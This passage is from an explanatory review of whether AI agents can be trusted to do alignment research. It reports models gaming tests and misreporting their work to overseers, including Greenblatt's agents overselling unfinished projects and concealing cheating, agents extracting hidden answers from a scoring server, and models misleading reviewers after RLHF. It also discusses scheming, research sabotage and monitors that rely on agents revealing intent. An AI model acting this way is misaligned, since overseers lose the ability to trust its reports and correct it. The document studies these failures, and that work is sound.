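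Some connections between studies are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internals. Others come from biases the reviewers share or training the AI agents have in common. Studies can also be connected as a group even when no two of them are connected. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each one lands and whether they match. You can't use any one of these three facts to predict another, but you can work out the third from any two.

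New connections between papers can also appear. Several papers might have assumed that a system couldn't manipulate its own training. If its successor learned to do so, those papers would all become unreliable at once.

Basing the assessment on fewer studies would make their connections easier to see, and one decisive experiment would remove the problem. But if an AI agent chose the most important studies from thousands, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from other kinds of safety case. One is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. It could help, but it can only include connections that somebody has thought of.

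### How much judgement does an alignment MVP need?

Carlsmith expects people to need more conceptual research to reach a safe superintelligence. But he is cautiously optimistic that they can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that they can't test. They might mainly need much more of the experimental work they already do. He says this isn't circular, since building an AI that can do physics wouldn't necessarily require people to do a lot of physics. Once they had automated experimental research, they could use it to find better ways of judging conceptual work.

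Some people argue that experiments can't provide the understanding needed to align a superintelligence. They think this requires understanding it as deeply as rocket engineers understand rockets, which calls for new theories of minds and values. Carlsmith agrees that alignment will take deep understanding, but asks how much of the theory behind rockets or nuclear reactors was impossible to test. Others worry that a superintelligence could take over before anyone could experiment on it. Carlsmith replies that it would be easier to contain if people only examined its internals and didn't use it for anything. He thinks both arguments are even weaker for an alignment MVP, which would be much less powerful.

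The rocket comparison supports Carlsmith's argument less than it seems to. Engineers learned to build rockets partly by watching them explode on test stands, and alignment researchers can't safely learn from a superintelligence that way.

Bowkis and colleagues could accept that an alignment MVP requires no major new theory. Their main concern is that people will misjudge what the existing evidence shows. Carlsmith partly agrees. He says that any safety case for an alignment MVP involves some conceptual work, because people have to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He questions whether this is so much work that they would need a lot of AI help. The ten studies suggest that the amount of work isn't the only difficulty, since the assessors needed no new theory but could still be wrong by a factor of thousands if they overlooked one shared assumption.

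The answer also depends on what the alignment MVP has to do. One reader who disagreed with Carlsmith's optimism thought they might be imagining systems with different abilities, and worried that the essay was unclear about how much alignment work people would have to finish before they had an MVP. Carlsmith answered that readers could assume an MVP is ready for a full hand-off, and that this wouldn't change his analysis much. But that assumption makes his optimism harder to justify, because people need stronger evidence to trust an AI with unsupervised research than to use one whose work they will still check.

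His view is most plausible for the early stage of delegation, when people choose the measures and interpret the results while AI agents run the experiments. People would still make mistakes, but they could draw on their own research experience. The view is less plausible for the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which agents design the measures and write most of the safety assessments.

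Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to test how well agents make these judgements. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a completed project that is too recent to be in their training data, and see whether they continue the project as well as people did. They could also test whether agents accurately predict sets of events that depend on one another. Like Clymer's test with a year of withheld safety research, these tests cover only questions with known answers.

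## How could AI research mislead the people who check it?

An AI system can mislead reviewers without scheming, by making an honest mistake in its research and presenting the result so convincingly that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside to focus on this possibility. Human researchers make serious mistakes too, but the paper gives several reasons why reviewers may miss more of them when the researcher is an AI.

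### Training for approval

Human scientists want reviewers to like their papers, but training on human feedback (RLHF) pushes a language model much further towards pleasing reviewers. As Wentworth argued, this training favours mistakes that people regularly overlook, so a model can learn to mislead its reviewers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models could learn to mislead people by accident. In most earlier experiments, researchers had deliberately prompted or trained models to mislead. This team put models through ordinary RLHF and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

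In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run the programs and write their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

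The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward. One reward imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The team rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests.

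| Task and reward | Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Reviewers who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the reviewers weren't trying less hard.

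Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on the tests they wrote, and faulty programs often passed them all. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being right, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which shows that the feedback had caused the problem.

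The team also tried a method of detecting deception from a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) at recognising flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it, the method did little better than chance. The imaginary deception detector described earlier, which had learned from lies told on instruction, failed in a similar way.

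The models in these experiments were small and are now very old, and an alignment researcher would spend more than ten minutes on an important paper. The programming reward also copied a known weakness of the reviewers, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned to exploit it. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about reviews of alignment research. But the experiments do show that common training methods can make a model's mistakes more convincing without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues add that developers who check a few examples by hand may not notice this, because the same answers can mislead them too.

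### Unfamiliar mistakes, shared mistakes and too much to read

Reviewers find mistakes partly by knowing which ones people tend to make, but an AI may make different ones. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test can see the file's name and infer that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check it. A reviewer who did notice could rename the file in seconds, but other clues might be harder to remove. Models can sometimes identify a text's author from very slight features of style, so a model might recognise an AI-written test even if the file had a harmless name.

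AI researchers are also more alike than human researchers. Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and different models may have learned from much the same data or from the same flawed reward. Suppose a company has one copy build a deception detector, a second review it and a third repeat the experiment. If the model assumes that lies told on instruction resemble other lies, all three copies may make that assumption, and the review and repeat experiment would then add very little evidence that the detector works. A human team could share the same assumption, but its members have had different teachers and read different things.

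AI agents may also produce more research than people can check carefully. Five reviewers who each spend 40 hours a week reading AI-written reports could give an hour to each report if the agents produced 200 a week, but only six minutes if they produced 2,000. Six minutes is about as long as the reviewers had in the 2024 experiment. The team could instead read a tenth of the 2,000 reports properly and leave the rest unread. People become more likely to accept a machine's output under this kind of pressure.

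In the hardest case, reviewers have plenty of time but can't follow the argument. An agent might compare the records of thousands of training runs and conclude that the next model is safe because of a pattern that matches no concept people have. The agent could be right, and reviewers could check whether the pattern had predicted how past models behaved, but they would have no independent way to judge whether it still held for a much more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues raise this as a possibility for research on superintelligence, and it is the most speculative of their reasons.

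They also say that people can still catch many of the errors in current AI research fairly easily, but they worry that this will change as companies give agents work that is harder to check.

### Overselling in 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the change is already visible on difficult tasks. In April 2026 he reported that the AI agents he had used for long projects, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He often thought a project was going well and later found that much less had been done. If a human colleague behaved like this, he would consider them pathologically dishonest.

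Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and the model's summary described the old versions as a way to keep the program compatible. Another time, AI agents wrote a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but each one gave away the result of one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problems. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it immediately identified the flaw.

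Greenblatt had a similar experience with several agents that were competing to improve a score. He asked another model to compare and merge their approaches. One approach had scored much higher by blatantly cheating, but the merging model didn't point this out, and he wasted time tuning the combined version. Again, the model said there had been cheating as soon as he asked.

These answers are encouraging in one way, because a dishonest human probably wouldn't own up so readily. Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. But he got the truth by asking the right question, and Wentworth's objection to delegation was that people often won't know what to ask.

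Separate AI reviewers helped Greenblatt, but the agents' reports misled them as well. Some reviewers accepted cheating even after he had told them to look for that kind. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Projects in which an agent had cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. AI reviewers' high scores on planted errors may therefore overstate how well they would check research done by AI agents. In those tests, researchers inserted errors into other people's papers, which contained no explanations meant to make the errors look acceptable.

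Greenblatt's best guess is that training has taught the models to make their work look successful, because the people or programs that grade difficult tasks can't reliably tell whether it is. He doesn't think the models are deliberately working against anyone. He also warns that his use is unusual, because he gives agents very hard tasks and leaves them running for a long time. It isn't always clear whether a given failure comes from bad motives or lack of ability.

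### What the companies measure

The companies' own tests put some numbers on this. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly and counts how often they try to cheat the tests. It then repeats the exercise with an instruction not to cheat. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results from the document that Anthropic published with that model:

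| Model | Cheating rate by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on impossible coding tasks too. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the model falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures, because a model can lie about a task without cheating on it, and vice versa.

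Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if each model had made 40 attempts. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts, which could easily be luck. The effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is harder to attribute to luck, since it would be a fall from 18 attempts to 5. But instructions don't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives results for impossible tasks that involve operating a computer. With the instruction, Mythos Preview's cheating rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

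Models don't cheat this often in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But alignment researchers may ask for something impossible without realising it. If a company asks an agent for evidence that its next model is safe, and the model isn't safe, the honest answer is that no sound evidence exists. An agent that tends to produce something rather than report failure is dangerous here, even if it is otherwise reliable.

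Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, is more reassuring. It reports no new concerning alignment properties in the model and says the company had judged the more capable Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk. A model could pose very low risk and still oversell its research. Greenblatt found the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 similarly reassuring, and more so than his own experience of the models. He attributed the difference partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic having improved the models on the specific things it measures. He also suspected that commercial incentives might lead companies to understate such problems.

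### When the researcher works against the reviewers

A scheming system would make errors on purpose, which changes what reviewers can learn from their own record of catching errors. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings and 20 are wrong. Reviewers understand the subjects of 800 findings well and catch 97.5% of the errors in them. They catch only 10% of the errors in the other 200.

If the errors are spread evenly, 16 fall in the well-understood findings and 4 in the others. Reviewers catch 16 of the 20 in total, so about 4 get through. A company that measured this by planting errors at random would conclude that its reviewers catch 80%. That figure is accurate for randomly placed errors, but if a system places all 20 where the reviewers are weakest, 18 get through.

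An AI system could mislead reviewers even if it made very few errors. A system that falsified one finding in 1,000 would be 99.9% accurate, but the decision to deploy the next system could depend on the false one. Training for approval also favours errors that reviewers tend to miss, but it doesn't target them deliberately. A scheming AI could choose to falsify the findings that matter most, and change its behaviour when the reviewers changed their checks.

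Carlsmith first analyses delegation on the assumption that the AI systems aren't scheming. Without that assumption, reviewers need much higher standards. He compares an employer who thinks an employee may be trying to flatter them, and so needs to be careful, with one who thinks the employee is trying to ruin the company, and so needs a different kind of assessment. People's good record of judging physics and biology is less reassuring here, because physicists and biologists have seldom had to deal with colleagues who were sabotaging the field.

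Scheming also weakens his hope that commercial pressure will make AI research easier to evaluate in general. That hope depends on alignment research having the same problems as other fields. A schemer might do honest work on new medicines, or on making AI more capable, and sabotage only the research that could expose it. It could also hold back good ideas, which would leave no error to find.

Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* presents nine machine-learning projects and sabotaged versions of them. Neither leading AI models nor people working with AI help could reliably tell which were sabotaged. This result matters even without assuming that a system would want to sabotage research, because it shows how much the checks depend on the system's good intentions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examine those intentions by placing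 models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and watching for sabotage of safety research. They also measure whether the models can tell such a simulation from real use.

If developers suspect scheming, Carlsmith thinks they should first look for another plan, such as slowing AI development. Failing that, they could use the suspect systems only for work that people can check without relying on the systems' honesty. He is more hopeful about this for experiments than for conceptual research, where the checks are weaker. He would want it to be temporary, and would use the time to find out how to rule scheming out.

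### Which danger is greater?

An undetected error does more harm if it comes from scheming, but scheming may not be the more likely way for delegation to fail. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first systems able to do expert alignment research might not scheme if they arrived soon and resembled the models of the time. He also doubts that the work requires a system with long-term goals of its own, because each agent could do a limited task. Some people believe that any AI capable of serious science would start to scheme, and he notes that this implies strong predictions about how much science people can do with AI before scheming starts. In the 2026 discussion of the Redwood Research essay, one participant still thought current systems were very unlikely to be scheming.

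In that essay, Greenblatt names several possible futures. In "Slopolis", highly capable AI systems do poor work that looks good, in areas that are hard to check. In "Schemeria", companies keep catching their systems pursuing hidden aims. He considered Slopolis more likely than Schemeria around the time AI fully automates AI research. Models mostly reasoned in readable text and had no hidden long-term memory, which made it harder for them to scheme without getting caught. But he expected developers to remove at least one of those limits before then, and said he would be much more worried about scheming if they did. At much higher capability, he would be very worried about it in any case.

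In "Lurkville", the systems scheme but wait and avoid getting caught. This would look the same as a future in which everything goes well, so it is hard to tell the two apart by observation. Poor work, by contrast, leaves evidence, such as the program that still used its old functions.

Careless research by a system with no hidden aims could also lead a company to approve a successor that has them. Precautions against sabotage by the first system would not prevent this, because that system never attempted sabotage. So even someone who thinks scheming will eventually be the greater danger has reason to care about honest mistakes in earlier research.

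One hopeful reply is that developers can fix the misconduct because people can see it. A company whose agents fake test results will lose customers and slow down its own research, so it has a reason to fix the problem and examples to learn from. This is how iterative design ought to work. Opus 4.7's better response to the instruction not to cheat may be a small example. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear.

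He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would continue on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts disagree and no program can grade the answer. Much depends on how the companies try to fix this. If they collect better training data for programming and other easily verified work, their agents could become excellent at capabilities research with little benefit to alignment research. Methods that make a model try harder at everything would help much more. Greenblatt thinks these methods might mostly solve the problem for systems that aren't scheming, but would do little by default against those that are.

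An AI agent could mislead its reviewers even when it is trying to be honest. Suppose developers completely stop agents from overselling their work, and an agent does its best to work out whether its successor is safe. If the question is too hard for it, it could reach a wrong answer that convinces both itself and its reviewers. Developers would find no cheating or suspicious reports to investigate, and the agents' improved behaviour would give them more reason to believe the answer.

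## What have automated alignment researchers achieved, and who checked them?

In 2026 Anthropic published three studies in which AI agents did alignment research with little human help. The agents raised the scores on the problems they worked on, and in two of the studies they outscored human researchers. In all three, a computer could score each attempt soon after the agents made it. When researchers outside Anthropic gave agents two open-ended questions, experts rejected both resulting papers.

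Each study had some way to tell good work from bad. For delegating alignment research to AI, it matters whether the same check would still exist for a system more capable than its overseers.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), the smallest of Anthropic's studies, describes an agent that tries to fix a model's bad behavior, starting from one example. The agent generates similar requests, pairs them with harmless ones and retrains the model, adjusting the mixture after each attempt. It reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) in a small open model from 68% to 42% on a public benchmark. The improvement in a second model was much smaller, because most of the training had to go into preserving the model's other abilities. The agent automated only the fixing part of the iterative design loop, since a person or an auditing tool had to notice the bad behavior and supply the first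 example.

### Training a strong model with a weak one's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied this problem by having weak models supervise stronger ones. A weak model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and a strong model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to perform much better than the weak one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

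The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a score on the same test questions. Suppose the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the weak model's labels, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

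The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). They proposed ideas, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so an agent could get its score, the PGR, only by sending its predictions to a server.

Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent methods while the two people tuned existing ones. Still, the agents succeeded with several research directions the authors had expected to fail.

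Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, then trained it more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Others were stranger, but Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent coming up with them.

The agents did need some direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary, reports that the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Agents without one soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Telling agents exactly which steps to follow also hurt their progress.

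### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The server held the correct answers, so agents couldn't raise their scores by writing persuasive reports. But they found other ways to score higher without solving the problem.

In one maths task, models had to judge whether an answer was correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and ignored the weak model. In a coding task, agents ran the programs that their model was meant to judge to see which ones worked. Agents also trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation. They extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction, submitting again and seeing whether the score rose.

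None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

The researchers caught the shortcuts and disqualified the entries that used them. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same questions and probably makes the method look better than it is.

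The team had set aside questions that were harder or came from different sources, which is a standard way to catch methods that exploit quirks in the training data. On maths and coding, some of the shortcuts worked on those questions too, so a harder test would not have exposed every trick. Somebody had to look at what the agents were doing, because nothing in the scores looked wrong.

### Would the methods work without correct answers?

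Researchers need correct labels to calculate a PGR, both to score the test and to train the model used for comparison. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would often lack those labels. If they had them, they could train the system on them directly. Otherwise, they would have to develop a method on tasks with known answers and then trust it on tasks without known answers, so the method must work on new tasks.

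The researchers took the agents' two best methods for the chat task and applied them to maths and coding, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice what the best human-tuned method achieved. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened the results on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

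Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said the results had "vanished in production", but a single trial can't establish that. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the model's own judgements badly by making it choose between two answers with a single letter. The best method might have improved the score more, but nobody has shown that it would.

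Anthropic hopes people could use a general solution to this problem to train agents on fuzzy tasks, such as planning research projects. But they would then be relying on the method for tasks where they couldn't use PGR to check that it was working.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents kept trying for up to two days.

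For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method scores zero overall if its score on any benchmark does not improve.

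The team had clearly learned from the April study. Agents never saw the test questions. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't revise once it knew the result. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The researchers then tested the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures on a benchmark they had hidden from the agents, and it beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all of the automated audits, which rated each model on the worst thing it did in a conversation.

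These results are much stronger than high scores on the original benchmarks alone would have been. But the hidden test was sometimes close to the visible ones. For power seeking, it used unseen games from the same collection of text games the agents were already being scored on.

### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

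But the agents saw a score after every attempt and could change their approach, whereas the humans submitted a plan and never found out how it did. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A plan scores zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve, and its author might have corrected that after seeing the result. The experiment therefore measures the value of iteration as much as the ability of AI. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

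The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points above that method's true value.

Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all the human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

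Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers about which method to try. But people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and the agents mostly refined methods that people had published. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published technique.

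### What the checks missed

Training a model to behave better can make it worse at other things, so the researchers rejected methods that damaged its general abilities. They tested knowledge, maths and instruction following, using 200 to 300 questions for each. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions the intervals are wide, so a method could pass despite a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points.

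Scores for following instructions fell with the reported methods on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each method passed the check because its fall, taken alone, could be chance. But if training had no effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results weren't fully independent, since they shared some models and questions, but the pattern still suggests a real decline that the check was too weak to detect. Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. But Anthropic says in its summary that the agents improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

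The benchmark scores also seem to have become a poorer guide as the agents pushed them higher. For two of the failures, the team audited methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, where the audit runs from 1 to 10 and lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The audit therefore showed no improvement from the middle of the ranking to the top. Results were similar for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data. With only four methods for each failure, the researchers couldn't tell whether progress had stopped or was too slow to measure.

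A monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it had created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none was among the methods the team reported.

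The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor found, and the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

Claude models did most of the checking. Copies of Opus 4.8 approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audits. The public benchmarks provided a more independent check, but they exist because people had already recognised these failures and could say what a good answer looked like. A more capable system could take the same tests, but its overseers would have more trouble telling whether a good score meant good behaviour, and they would have no benchmark for a failure nobody had noticed.

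### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Another trial resembles one step in the process that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each AI system helps align the next. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training relevant to alignment but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models.

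Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any set that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The 65% comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for, so it may partly reflect a good fit to that audit. Anthropic's usual training presumably targets many problems that the audit doesn't measure. Anthropic calls the new solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure compares a fix for ten measured failures with an effort to align the whole model. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement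 learning on other tasks.

An automated audit could keep running no matter how capable the tested model became, but its findings would depend on whether a weaker model could provoke and recognise a stronger one's misbehaviour. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were so close in capability that the trial provides little evidence about larger gaps.

### When there is no score to improve

The agents in Anthropic's studies never had to decide what counted as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that did. They took the main research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so that the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data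 had changed in character.

For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August study, had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and extra computing power to write a paper. An author of the original paper then reviewed the result.

The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Beforehand, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%.

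Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued in its paper that no such signal could help. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In alignment research, an agent might make the same mistake by checking a model for six possible signs of deception, finding none, and concluding that the model was honest.

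The agents received plenty of criticism. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and one pointed out that six hand-made statistics couldn't rule out every other signal. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When a more lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited the recommendation in their final reports.

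Kirgis and colleagues think this shows that agents are better at judging research than at producing it. However, they can't tell how reliable the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

They found no significant reward hacking in the records. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them and reported negative results. If anything, the agents were too quick to accept failure, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

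The experiment was small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, spending far longer on the research than the agents did. Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their interpretation. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and got a similar result. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research, but they plan to test newer models.

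Nguyen and the other reviewer could judge the papers confidently because they had worked on the same questions for months. It is encouraging that they noticed the faults. But like Clymer's test with withheld safety research, this check works only for questions people have already answered, so nobody could use it to find out whether an agent had solved a new alignment problem.

In other experiments, researchers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, and a workshop and a conference have each accepted one. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Peer review could remain usable for longer than checks that require a known answer, because reviewers don't need to have answered the question first, but it is also much weaker.

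### Is designing the tests now the hard part?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic adds that many cheap attempts may make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work. This fits the contrast between the August study and the NeurIPS experiment. Opus 4.8 made steady progress when it had a score to guide it, but couldn't identify what to change when it had only written criticism. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

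If people can build a good test, agents can use it far more often than human researchers could. In the August study, a few dozen benchmarks were enough to guide work on 1,601 methods. But a bad benchmark can do more harm than a bad method, because it can mislead the agents for an entire run rather than waste half an hour of computing.

Building a good test took much human judgement. The researchers inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. They also needed several benchmarks for each failure. When they scored agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made performance worse on the other. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to know in advance which benchmarks will lead to improvements that last.

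In another experiment, agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a larger open model. The highest-scoring version got 48 on the combined safety measure, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version they accepted scored less than 22. They had added the check on refusals in advance because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. In the April study, nobody had foreseen the agents' shortcuts, so the researchers had no checks ready for them.

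The problem Wentworth described therefore applies to designing evaluations, because people have to know what could go wrong before they can test for it. The agents made iterative design much faster, but only for failures that people could already measure.

The loop may not stay this fast, even for measurable failures. Training runs in the August study took half an hour, so agents could try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

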